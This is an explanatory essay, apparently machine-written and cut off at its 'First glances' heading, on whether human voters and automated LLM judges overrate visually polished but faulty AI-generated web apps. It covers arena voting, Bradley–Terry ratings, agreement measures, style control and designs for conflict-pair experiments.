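# Visual appeal, correctness and human preference in the automated grading of AI-generated software

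## How people and automated judges grade generated software

In the automated grading of AI-generated software, language models score programs that other language models have written, or choose between them. Models now build whole applications from a sentence or two of ordinary English, faster than people can check them. Companies and researchers use the grades to rank models on leaderboards, decide which model to use, and train new ones. The grades are useful only if they reflect what people want from software. Some automated judges appear to give too much credit to programs that look good, and people may well do the same.

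Suppose someone asks two models for a budgeting app that records expenses and shows how much money is left at the end of the month. One app has soft colours, rounded cards and a ring chart that fills up as money is spent, but its Save button doesn't work, so every entry disappears when the page is reloaded. The other is a grey table with the browser's default buttons, but it adds up correctly and saves the entries. Two programs like these, where one looks better and the other works better, are called a conflict pair.

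Visual appeal is how good a program's interface looks, regardless of whether the program works. Correctness is whether the program does what the user asked when someone runs it. Maintainability is how easily other developers can understand, change and extend the code.

How people examine an app limits which of its qualities they can judge. Someone who glances at a screenshot can judge visual appeal and almost nothing else, since a dead button looks the same as a working one. Two minutes of use reveal some of the correctness, depending on what the user tries. In an expense tracker, for example, a user who enters three expenses and sees the chart update may leave satisfied without ever reloading the page to check that the expenses were saved. A developer who reads the code would probably notice that the Save button doesn't save anything, but has to imagine how the chart looks and can only guess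 how hard the code will be to change. The developer who inherits the app and has to add a second currency a year later will find out how hard it is, but long after the vote has ended.

### Tests, votes and judges

Programs are traditionally graded with a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should give. Tests are easy to repeat and unaffected by a program's appearance. But someone must decide in advance what the right behaviour is and where in the program to find it, and a request for a budgeting app specifies neither. One model may build an app with a Save button, while another builds one that saves after every keystroke. A script that looks for the button would fail the second app, even though its user would have no complaint. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well judges predict people's choices, uses web development as its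 test case both because requests are open-ended in this way and because much of a web app's quality shows only when someone interacts with it.

People can judge software made for such requests, usually by pairwise vote. Each voter sees two programs made for the same request, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. Judging programs by reading their code is hard because the reader has to run them in their head. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a voting platform for generated code, therefore runs the programs and lets voters try them. Voting is still slow and expensive. Arena, the company that runs the best-known voting sites, says a new model needs days of voting before it has a dependable rank.

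An automated judge, which is a language model or an agent built on one, can do the same job in minutes. The judge receives the request along with the code, a screenshot or both. Some judges are computer-use agents, which open the program and operate it by clicking and typing. A judge may score each program separately or compare two directly, with or without a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one by one. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had models score each program from 1 to 5 on criteria grouped under functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity, and the program with the higher total won. Because the scores are added together, a program in a conflict pair can make up for points lost to a broken button with points gained for its interface.

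Arena has also built another kind of judge, a reward model, which it trains on past human votes to give programs a numerical score. It converts the difference between two programs' scores into the probability that a voter would prefer one to the other. Arena uses these probabilities as simulated votes to give a newly released model a provisional rating until enough people have voted. Because the reward model learns from human votes, it also learns any preference the voters had for programs that look good.

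### WebDev Arena and Code Arena

Much of the human evidence comes from two of Arena's sites. WebDev Arena opened in December 2024. A visitor typed a request, two models each wrote a web app, and the visitor tried both and voted for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". Arena told every model that it was an engineer who was also a great designer, and that it should keep to a consistent colour palette and make the app interactive and functional. All the code had to fit in one file, so maintainability was barely a factor.

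Many visitors clicked a sample request on the front page instead of writing their own. When Arena removed duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the ranking barely changed. Ties made up 26% of votes, and most of these were "both bad" verdicts, which made up 18% of all votes. The usual causes were missing libraries, code that would not compile, and apps that failed to keep track of their own data. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site showed voters these faulty apps too. Correctness therefore certainly affects votes when a fault is obvious, such as an error message where the app should be, but the vote totals do not measure how often people missed less obvious faults, such as the faulty Save button.

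Code Arena took over the web development leaderboard on 12 November 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena did not carry over earlier votes because it judged that votes collected under the old conditions would contaminate the new ones. Models now work as agents that create files, edit them and run commands. Since July 2026 they can also give an app a database and user accounts, so a budgeting app, for example, can keep its entries on a server. Arena has sorted more than 250,000 requests into seven overlapping categories, including games, marketing pages, and trackers and dashboards.

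Code Arena shows the voting buttons only after the voter has previewed both apps. The voter may also open the code and the database, but may vote without testing functions such as saving. Only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count towards the ranking. Anyone may vote, and Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. The company expects voters to consider functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste, but does not set how much each should count.

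### From votes to ratings

A leaderboard needs one number per model, and most pairs of models have met only a few times or never. Arena fills the gaps with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It assumes that each model has a fixed strength R, and that the difference between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, which RTS Arena, a site that rates language models and human players together, writes out in full, the formula is:

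P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, the power of ten is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes between them. A 200-point lead gives 76% and a 400-point lead 91%. The expected share depends only on the difference between the two scores. The choice of 400 only sets the scale, and the constant that the company adds to keep the scores in the range of chess ratings shifts them all equally, so neither changes the predictions.

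Arena (2026) reports that its leaderboard for web apps in plain HTML had 218,358 votes on 165 models on 4 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 1,854 points, 18 ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol. By the formula, Astra should win about 53 in 100 votes against Sol, and about 72 in 100 against the fifteenth-place model, which was 161 points behind Astra.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. It maximises the sum over all votes of y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that A wins and y is 1 if A won and 0 if A lost. The older Elo system instead adjusts two players' ratings after each game, which gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. A released model mostly stays the same, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by the project from which the company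 grew, gives this as a reason for the change to Bradley–Terry. The change made the ratings steadier and their margins of error more accurate. Bradley–Terry can also include extra terms, for example to control for the style of an answer.

In a conflict pair, a vote for the handsome app because of its ring chart and a vote for the plain app because of its Save button raise their makers' ratings in the same way. LMSYS also counted a tie as half a win and half a loss (y = ½), so a tie between two unusable programs affects the ratings in the same way as a tie between two excellent ones.

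### Measuring a judge against people

The simplest measure of a judge is its agreement rate, the share of pairs on which it picks the program that people picked. This rate is meaningful only in comparison with guessing. With two options, random guessing agrees half the time. If ties count as a third answer, random guessing agrees a third of the time, but always giving the most common answer can do better. The 654 pairs in *WebDevJudge* carry 269 verdicts for one program, 276 for the other and 109 ties, so a judge using that strategy would score 42%.

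Including or excluding ties can change the agreement rate more than the choice of judge does. When Li and colleagues had two experts compare 100 pairs of web apps without a rubric, the experts agreed 65.0% of the time with ties included and 91.3% with ties excluded. Their disagreements were mostly about whether the difference between two apps was too small to pick a better one.

Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement between two raters for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer, then kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a voter agree on 85% of pairs. If each picks model A half the time, c is 0.5 and kappa is 0.70. If model A is so strong that each picks it nine times in ten, c rises to 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²) and kappa falls to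 0.17. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test models, warns that kappa can fall in this way when one model wins most comparisons.

People also disagree with each other, so a judge can hardly be expected to match all of them. The human ceiling is the rate at which people agree with one another on the same pairs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). This suggests that the judge is nearly as consistent with people as they are with each other, even though it disagreed with them on about one label in eight.

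A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another, so calling human agreement a "ceiling" is slightly misleading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs without ties, while people agreed with one another on only 81%. This does not make GPT-4 the better judge, because a judge can score higher by siding with the majority. If nine voters in ten prefer one of two apps, two voters chosen at random agree 82% of the time, but a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random voter 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, where people agree on 81% of pairs, such a judge could reach as much as 89%.

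*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison fairer by giving the human the same advantage as the judge. It compares each human rater with the median of the others, much as it compares the judge with the median of the whole panel. The ratings cover code and the notes that developers write about code. For maintainability, the ceiling set by human agreement may be low. When nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, their agreement was only 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

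The ceiling also depends on who the people are and what instructions they get. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one automated judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Instructions can matter as much. When Li and colleagues gave annotators a rubric for each request in a trial on 50 pairs, agreement with ties included rose to 92.0%. Some of that gain must come from clearer thinking, but a rubric also tells people what to look for. Annotators whose rubric includes "entries survive a reload" will press Save. High agreement under a rubric is therefore weak evidence about what the same people would choose without one.

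Language models that compare two programs tend to favour the one shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for a direct verdict and then swapped the programs, it chose the same program both times on 83.3% of pairs, and nearly all the other verdicts favoured the program in second place. If a judge prefers the better-looking app only when it comes second, its verdict is not evidence that it favours looks. Researchers therefore often show each pair in both orders. They may average the two results, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, or count a verdict that flips as a tie, as the MT-Bench study did. In May 2026 Arena reported that human voters also leaned towards the model on the left in one stream of its votes, taken from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. It added a term to the Bradley–Terry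 fit to cancel the effect on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

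## Four views of what a judge's liking for looks shows

Suppose an automated judge sees the two budgeting apps in both orders and picks the one with the ring chart and the broken Save button each time, so the order can't explain its choice. Perhaps people like polish too, and the judge has learned to predict their choices. Perhaps the judge has made a mistake that someone using the app would avoid. People's votes may also be a poor measure of software quality, in which case a judge could match them and still be a bad guide. Or the choice may depend on this task and on what the judge received, rather than on a general liking for looks.

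### People like polish too

A request for a budgeting app comes with no written specification, so the best available standard is which app people choose. The judge's task is to predict that choice. People who compare two apps give some credit to the better-looking one. If these premises are true, a judge that gave no credit for looks would do its task badly.

This argument is reconstructed from practice. Arena already uses a reward model as a stand-in for voters, and *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, which announced Code Arena when the company was still called LMArena, counts aesthetics among the things that voters assess. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, also treat looks as part of quality. They asked people which of two apps looked better, which design better suited its task, which app was easier to use and which they trusted more. Looks can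 also be useful in themselves. A ring chart shows at a glance how much money is left, while the owner of the grey table has to find the figure.

A judge that predicts people's choices well may pick the better-looking app more often than people do. If 60 in 100 voters prefer the ring chart in every pair of this kind, a judge agrees with them most often by always picking the ring chart. Always choosing the better-looking app therefore does not prove that a judge likes looks more than people do. A better test is to ask the judge how likely a voter is to pick the ring chart. An answer near 60% would be accurate, and 95% would overestimate how many voters prefer it.

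The most questionable premise is that people reward looks at the expense of function. A vote for the ring chart doesn't establish this, because the voter may never have reloaded the page. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who chose a polished but crashing Sudoku app over a plain, working one, but warns that the vote alone does not show how the rater weighed looks against reliability.

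### The judge makes a mistake

A person who presses a broken button finds out that it doesn't work, but a judge that only reads the code or looks at a screenshot has to infer this. Without evidence about whether the program works, the judge bases its verdict on the features it can see, and a screenshot shows appearance more clearly than anything else. The judge then picks an app that it would have rejected if it had detected the fault.

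Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* that judges that never operate an application can miss failures its users notice at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of a broken button on an app's opening page. Users can't reach the rest of the app, but its code is still there, and a judge that reads the code may give credit for it.

A judge can make this mistake even if it gives function twice as much weight as looks. Suppose the ring-chart app is 3 points better on looks and 3 points worse on function. With full information, the grey table wins by 3 points (2 × 3 − 3). In a screenshot, both apps appear to save their entries, so the judge sees no difference in function and the ring chart wins by 3. Reducing the weight this judge gives to looks would be the wrong remedy, because it lacks evidence about how the apps function.

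A judge may also have the evidence and misread it. The ring-chart app's code might contain a function called "saveExpense", with a comment saying that it stores the entry, when it actually stores nothing. A judge that relies on the name and the comment will mark the app as working. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that the wording of a judge's instructions and the presentation of code may distort automated evaluation in this way. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, study such biases in judges that assess correctness without a reference solution. Letting a judge run the program would supply missing evidence, but might not stop it from relying on a misleading comment.

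The argument is strongest for faults that nobody could miss, such as a crash on the opening page. It is much weaker for the faulty Save button, because a voter who never reloads the page has hardly better evidence than the judge. People also have no advantage when they only read code. *BigCodeArena* cites earlier studies in which people who had not run a program often misjudged whether it was correct.

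### A quick vote misses too much

A vote cannot reflect qualities of software that show only after the vote, and an agreement rate compares the judge only with the votes. A judge could therefore agree with every voter and still be useless for finding out whether expenses remain after a reload or how much work adding a second currency will take.

Ortiz and colleagues accept this limit on their own study, saying that their raters' short tasks with each app do not measure maintainability, accessibility or usability over a longer period. Li and colleagues go further and warn that raw votes "may reflect subjective bias rather than objective quality". Leaving out ties, their two experts agreed with the original WebDev Arena voters on only 77.4% of pairs, much less often than with each other. This does not prove the voters wrong, because the experts may have had different tastes, but it shows that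 a single vote is an unreliable guide to what two software experts would choose.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) offers weaker support. It found near-ties in 41% of comparisons on BigCodeArena, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena's ordinary chats, even though BigCodeArena's voters could run the code. It attributes this to people also considering readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface quality, which running a program does not fully reveal. But a near-tie can also mean that two models are about equally good.

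### Predicting a vote and measuring quality

The argument about quick votes depends on distinguishing a judge's ability to predict which program people will pick from its ability to measure how good the programs are. Chi and colleagues treat these as separate targets, with separate data for each, because an app can look better than another and still be broken.

A judge can be good at predicting which app voters will pick and still be bad at picking the app that works better. Suppose voters compare 100 pairs of apps. In 80 pairs, the same app looks better and works better, and voters pick it. In the other 20, one app looks better and the other works better, and voters pick the better-looking app in 14 of them. A judge that goes only by looks agrees with the voters on 94 pairs but picks the app that works better in only 80. A judge that goes only by function agrees with the voters on 86 pairs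 and picks the app that works better in all 100. Ranking the judges by agreement with voters therefore puts the first one ahead, although the second is more useful to anyone who needs a working program.

For other purposes the order is right. A company that wants to know which of two demos will impress visitors at a trade fair needs to predict their first impressions, and the judge that goes by looks does that better. The vote becomes a poor measure only when someone uses it to answer a question voters had no chance to investigate, such as whether the budgeting app will still have last month's expenses.

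### The bias has no fixed direction

Whether judges give too much weight to looks or to function depends on the task and the information they are given. If this is right, a liking for looks in one experiment is not evidence of a general bias.

The general claim is pieced together from several separate results. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* that judges of code completions gave more weight to function, and less to clarity, than developers did. Li and colleagues had judges compare pairs of web apps. Removing the code reduced the judges' agreement with people more than removing the screenshot did, which is hard to explain if looks were driving their verdicts. In the Sudoku example, it was the automated grader that chose the plain, working app.

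Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) raise a similar concern about charts. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, they asked models and people to choose between pairs of charts, and concluded that the models "risk filtering out informative, compelling displays". This was a pilot study, and charts don't have functions that can break as software does, but the results suggest that models do not always favour the displays that people find attractive.

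A judge shown only a screenshot of each budgeting app might pick the one with the ring chart. Given the code as well, the same judge might see that this app's Save button never stores anything, and switch to the one with the grey table. If it saw only two versions of the function that saves an expense, it would have no visual design to reward. It might then prefer a compact working version to a longer one that also works and is easier for a developer to read.

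A claim that the bias can go either way is hard to disprove unless it also predicts which way. One testable version is that judges give too much weight to whatever is clearest in the information they have, which would be looks in a screenshot and function in a short piece of code. Mittal and colleagues suggest something close to this for code completions, where judges seem to emphasise what they can check in the code in front of them. Like the argument that the judge makes a mistake, this version attributes errors to missing evidence, but it also predicts errors in favour of function.

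### Which views can be true together

People's votes can reflect a real liking for polish and still be a poor measure of the software. A voter may sincerely prefer the ring chart without knowing that the entries will vanish. A judge can predict that vote correctly, but the vote doesn't show whether the software saves entries.

Chatbot rankings raised the same problem before generated apps did. LMSYS (2024) described two imaginary models, one with correct but terse answers and one with weaker substance but long, attractively formatted answers. It then produced rankings that control for answer length, headings, bold text and lists. Such rankings are useful only if voters like these features and readers want to know how the models compare without them. Few people ask a chatbot for more bold text, but a user may have asked for an attractive app, so removing the effect of looks from a ranking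 of apps would be harder to justify.

The view that people like polish and the view that the judge makes a mistake conflict only over how much credit looks should get. Both are partly right if informed users would accept slightly less reliability for a pleasant interface, but the judge's scores favor pleasant interfaces even when the software is much less reliable.

People can notice faults that judges miss and still overlook others when they vote. Nearly everyone notices a blank page, but few voters reload a budgeting app to see whether it kept their entries. If voters overlook faults, a judge that disagrees with them may be right, which makes a judge's mistakes harder to prove. To show that the judge is wrong, researchers then need a test of the program itself or the verdict of people who have used it thoroughly.

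### The four questions that divide them

Votes tell us most about what people value when the voters know that the Save button doesn't work. If many of these voters still pick the app with the ring chart, people like polish enough to give up function for it. If voters switch to the grey table once someone shows them the fault, they had picked the ring chart because they didn't know about the fault, which strengthens the case against quick votes. If voters find the fault themselves and reject the app, but the judge picks it, the judge has made a mistake.

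Developers can see qualities that someone trying an app cannot, such as whether the code is clear and easy to change. If developers prefer code with these qualities and voters' choices are unrelated to them, votes leave out something important. That omission matters less if the two groups usually prefer the same programs. Comparing judges with developers can also reveal that some judges put more weight on function than people do, which would favour the view that the bias has no fixed direction. Developers probably want more than correctness. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that human preferences in code correlate best with a score that combines functional correctness and following the user's other instructions.

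Researchers can test what sways a judge by adding a comment to an app's code, or changing the app's colours, without changing what the app does. Users never see the comment, so if it changes a verdict on correctness, the judge has made a mistake that a human taste for polish can't justify. Testing the effect of new colours requires a comparison with people. If the colours change people's choices as much as the judge's, the judge has learned a human taste. If they change the judge's choices much more, it has exaggerated that taste. A change that helps a program in one task and hurts it in another would be evidence against any general bias.

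One test is whether judges agree with voters more often and find more faults when they operate the program. If they do both, they were probably making mistakes for lack of evidence. Chi and colleagues found improvements in both, although one of their judges became no better at predicting votes. If judges find more faults but agree with voters no more often than before, voters either missed those faults or forgave them, and finding out which would take a study of informed voters. If neither improves, missing evidence was probably not the problem, unless the judges operate the program so clumsily that they mistake their own missed clicks for broken buttons.

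## How to tell a liking for looks from a liking for working software

Overall agreement with people can't show whether a judge is responding to looks or to function. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, people chose the better-looking app in 14 of the 20 conflict pairs. The judge that goes only by looks therefore agreed with them on 94 pairs, and the judge that goes only by function agreed on 86. If people had chosen the working app in 14 of the 20 instead, the two figures would be swapped.

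Knowing what people chose is not enough to identify the judge either. Suppose a third judge goes only by function but makes a mistake on one pair in ten, at random. It agrees with people on about 85 pairs, almost the same number as the judge that goes only by looks.

| Judge | Agreement if people choose the working app in 14 of 20 conflict pairs | Agreement if people choose the handsome app in 14 of 20 | Conflict pairs in which the judge picks the working app |
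|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only looks | 86% | 94% | 0 of 20 |
| Sees only function | 94% | 86% | 20 of 20 |
| Sees only function, slips on one pair in ten | 85% | 79% | 18 of 20 |

Only the last column distinguishes the two error-free judges. Their overall agreement with people differs by c(2q − 1), where c is the share of conflict pairs and q is the share of those pairs in which people choose the working app. Here that is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 points. If only one pair in twenty were a conflict pair, the difference would be 2 points, although the judges would still disagree about every conflict pair.

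The same ambiguity affects real results. Chi and colleagues trained reward models using only a screenshot of each game, and these agreed with voters on about 65% of 3,327 pairs. Voters may have rewarded attractive games, or the AI models that make better-looking games may also program them better, in which case a screenshot gives some evidence of how well a game works.

Nobody seems to have measured how common conflict pairs are. In *WebCraftBench*, looks and usability captured distinct aspects of an app's quality, and *I-WebGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of interactive scientific web pages, found that visually complete interfaces did not always respond as they should. Both results suggest that some conflict pairs exist. Chi and colleagues collected preferences from votes on Code Arena and checked correctness on games that users built in another part of the site. Because the two datasets cover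 different apps, they can't show how voters chose when the better-looking app was the faulty one.

### Style control

The best-known attempt to separate looks from substance began with chatbots. In 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

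Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. The regression estimates every β and γ together from the same votes. The style-controlled ranking uses only the β values, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

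To calculate z for each feature, LMSYS first divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the features so that their coefficients could be compared.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one with an extra unit of length on the rescaled measure would win about 56% of the votes, while an extra unit of headings would win it barely more than half. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of reward models trained on human preferences, also found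 that length had more influence than formatting.

The top model stayed first, but some others moved five or more places. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Some of these changes may have been overcorrections. LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational and that answers may be longer because they are better. For example, an answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, and the regression may attribute some of that advantage to length.

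Arena has not extended style control to web apps. It publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but it publishes only one version of its web development ranking. Its changelog records no style control for Code Arena up to 26 October 2026. In August 2025, according to the changelog, Arena temporarily returned its search ranking to the ordinary model because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. For web apps, Arena lists a breakdown by visual quality as a future direction.

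Appearance would also be harder to control for in web apps than in text answers. A script can count headings and bold passages, but it can't measure visual appeal. The number of colours or animations is a poor substitute, since a garish app may have plenty of both. Arena would probably need people, or a model tested against people, to rate screenshots.

### When looks are part of the request

Style control treats style as a confounder, something that distorts a measurement by getting mixed up with the quality being measured. The main objection to using it on web apps is that appearance is part of what users asked for. About 29% of the Code Arena requests that Arena analysed were for something modelled on a known product or interface. One user wanted a Windows 95 desktop, with draggable windows and a clock in the taskbar. An app with the right functions but the wrong appearance would not meet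 that request. *WebCoderBench* (2026), another benchmark of generated web apps, likewise lists visual quality beside functional alignment when it asks people what they care about most.

A ranking that removed the effect of looks would therefore remove part of what the models were asked to do. It might also fail to separate that effect from the rest of a model's strength. Suppose every app by model A looks exactly one unit better than every app by model B. Raising the coefficient for looks by 0.3 and lowering A's strength by 0.3 leaves every prediction about the two models unchanged, so we could not learn how much of A's success is due to its looks from any number of votes between them. The regression can separate looks from strength only if the difference in looks varies from one request to the next. Even then, A's best-looking apps may also be its best programmed, in which case the regression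 could attribute some of the effect of good programming to looks.

The objection is a strong reason not to replace the ordinary ranking, but a weaker reason not to publish a second one beside it, since someone who already has a designer may want to know which model writes the most reliable app. It matters even less when comparing judges with people. Researchers can fit the same regression to both sets of choices, with one term for looks and another for function, and compare the coefficients, much as Mittal and colleagues compared judges with developers on code completions. A judge that gives looks three times as much weight as people do exaggerates people's preference for looks, whether or not that preference is a good one. This doesn't solve the problem that good looks and good function tend to occur together.

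### Varying looks and faults on the same program

An experiment can vary looks and function separately. Researchers make four versions of one program, combining two levels of looks with two levels of function. For a budgeting app, two versions would have a ring chart and two a grey table, and one version of each design would save entries while the other lost them. Everything else stays the same, and the researchers know which versions work because they introduced the fault. The four versions can be compared in six pairs.

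| Pair | What differs |
|---|---|
| Ring chart that saves, grey table that saves | Looks only |
| Ring chart that loses entries, grey table that loses entries | Looks only |
| Grey table that saves, grey table that loses entries | Function only |
| Ring chart that saves, ring chart that loses entries | Function only |
| Ring chart that saves, grey table that loses entries | Both, in favour of the ring chart |
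| Ring chart that loses entries, grey table that saves | Looks against function: the conflict pair |

The pairs that differ only in looks or only in function can also be used to predict the result of the conflict pair. Suppose 70% of people choose the ring chart when both apps save, and 85% choose the app that saves when both are grey tables. In the Bradley–Terry model, the ring chart then adds 0.85 to an app's strength (the logarithm of 0.7/0.3), and working storage adds 1.73. A grey table that saves should therefore lead a ring chart that doesn't by 0.89, which means about 71% of people should choose it. If only half do, the effects of looks and function don't simply add up. Perhaps people check a good-looking app less carefully, or mind the fault less once they find it. Telling half the voters about the fault before they choose would help to decide between these explanations.

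Each person should see only one pair from each program. Someone who has just compared a grey table whose Save button works with one whose Save button doesn't will go straight to that button in the next pair. For the same reason, automated judges need a fresh session for each pair. They should also be given each pair in both orders.

Researchers have already built most of what is needed to separate a liking for looks from a liking for working software. *WebTestPilot* (2026), a study of automated web testing, sampled a tenth of 2,043 closed bug reports from real applications, sorted them into types and wrote similar faults into working apps. It left out crashes and purely cosmetic bugs. Some of its faults, such as a missing "Configure" button, would still change an app's looks as well as its function. Faults that produce wrong data, such as search results that still include deleted items, suit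 this purpose better.

Changing only an app's looks takes more care. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared apps that a coding agent wrote with and without a prompt about design. The 22 runs with the full prompt averaged 4.5 out of 5 for visual quality, and all 45 runs with no design prompt scored 3. The prompt did not make the apps work better, and occasionally they lost some function. A new prompt also produces a new program, which may differ in unintended ways. Editing only the colours, spacing and fonts of a finished app is safer, but researchers should still test every version afterwards.

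A conflict-pair study should use tests to decide which app works better, because people's impressions of usability can change with an app's looks. Sonderegger and Sauer (2010) gave each of 60 adolescents one of two simulated phones with identical functions, and those with the attractive phone rated it more usable. *Experimental investigation on the effects of website aesthetics on user performance* changed only the looks of a website, yet the site's ratings for usability and content changed too. If raters decided which app worked better, some of their liking for looks would be recorded as a judgement about function.

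The closest match with human participants is a study that predates AI-generated apps, *Is beautiful really usable?* (2012). Tuch, Roth and colleagues made four versions of an online shop, combining high or low aesthetics with high or low usability. Each of the 80 participants looked for items in one version and rated it before and after use. Looks did not affect how usable people found the shop, but usability affected how good they thought it looked after they had used it. The result with the phones was different, possibly because looks matter less when one version is plainly harder to use. The study can't show what people would choose in a conflict pair, because nobody saw two shops side by side. It does show that ratings of looks should come from people who have not yet used the app.

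The closest work on judges concerns text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to increase one feature at a time, such as jargon, while keeping the others roughly constant. It asked people and preference models to choose between the original and the rewrite, using 100 examples per feature for the people, and measured how often a model's choice differed from the human majority's. This is the right comparison, but it varies only one feature and includes no equivalent of a broken button. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026) varied several design features of infographics independently and asked people to choose between the results. It proposes repeating the experiment with models, but its infographics also have nothing that can break. No published study appears to have used the full two-by-two design on generated software with both people and judges.

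### How many votes a study would need

The main reason to plan the size of such a study is that small preferences take a surprising number of votes to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for this. If p is the share of people who choose one side and δ is its distance from one half, the number of votes needed, leaving out ties, is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a nonexistent preference at 5%, and the 1.28 gives the study a 90% chance of detecting a real preference of size δ. Because δ is squared, detecting a preference half as large takes four times as many votes.

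The same analysis counted two models as nearly tied if neither won more than 60% of the votes between them. In BigCodeArena's votes, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) were nearly tied. According to the analysis, each of these pairs would take more than 300 votes to settle, but its formula gives 263 votes at the 60% threshold and about 1,100 for the typical near tie, in which the winner had only about 55%.

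The 41% is probably too high, because the analysis included model pairs with as few as ten votes. A model that people really prefer 70% of the time will win only four to six of ten votes in about a third of cases, and will look nearly tied. The 17.6% for Chatbot Arena came from pairs with at least 200 votes, so some of the difference between the two sites may be due to chance.

Suppose again that people choose the working app in 14 of 20 conflict pairs. That isn't enough to establish a preference, since a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. With δ = 0.2, the formula gives a required sample of 66 votes on conflict pairs. Researchers who collect ordinary pairs need many more votes, because only some of those pairs will be conflict pairs.

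| People who choose the working app | Votes needed on conflict pairs | Ordinary pairs needed if 20% are conflict pairs | Ordinary pairs needed if 5% are conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66 | 330 | 1,320 |
| 65% | 117 | 585 | 2,340 |
| 60% | 263 | 1,315 | 5,260 |
| 55% | 1,052 | 5,260 | 21,040 |

These numbers are minimums. If a quarter of voters declare a tie, as on WebDev Arena, getting 66 usable votes takes about 90 voters. Votes on the same two apps also tend to agree, because everyone meets the same fault. If ten people vote on each pair and their votes have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many votes, or about 126. Building more programs is better than collecting more votes on each. Running a judge repeatedly on the same pair helps even less, since the runs will mostly repeat one another.

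Comparing a judge with people takes even more votes, because both rates are uncertain. If people choose the working app in 70% of conflict pairs and the judge in 50%, detecting the difference takes about 121 choices from each. If the judge's rate is 60%, it takes about 473. These figures assume that the two sets of choices are independent. Using the same pairs for both would usually reduce the number needed. *What Catches the Eye?* suggests showing models 50 to 100 pairs, which would be enough to detect a judge that nearly always chooses the better-looking app, but not one that favours looks only slightly more than people do.

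Code Arena's web development leaderboard had 391,241 votes by 19 June 2026, so votes are plentiful. Chi and colleagues have released 6,390 pairs of web apps with the voters' choices. If one app looks better and the other works better in 5% of these pairs, there are about 320 such conflict pairs, enough to detect a 60% preference. To find them, someone would have to test both apps in every pair and have people who had never used the apps rate their screenshots. The released pairs leave out ties and apps that failed to build, so they would show how voters treat less obvious faults, such as a Save button that does nothing.

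## What people choose when they use the finished program

A vote for the ring-chart app means something different after a glance, a few minutes' use or a month of relying on it. Researchers have studied first glances and short use since the 1990s, mostly with cash machines and online shops. Several recent studies have asked people to compare generated programs, but hardly anyone has studied long-term use.

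### First glances

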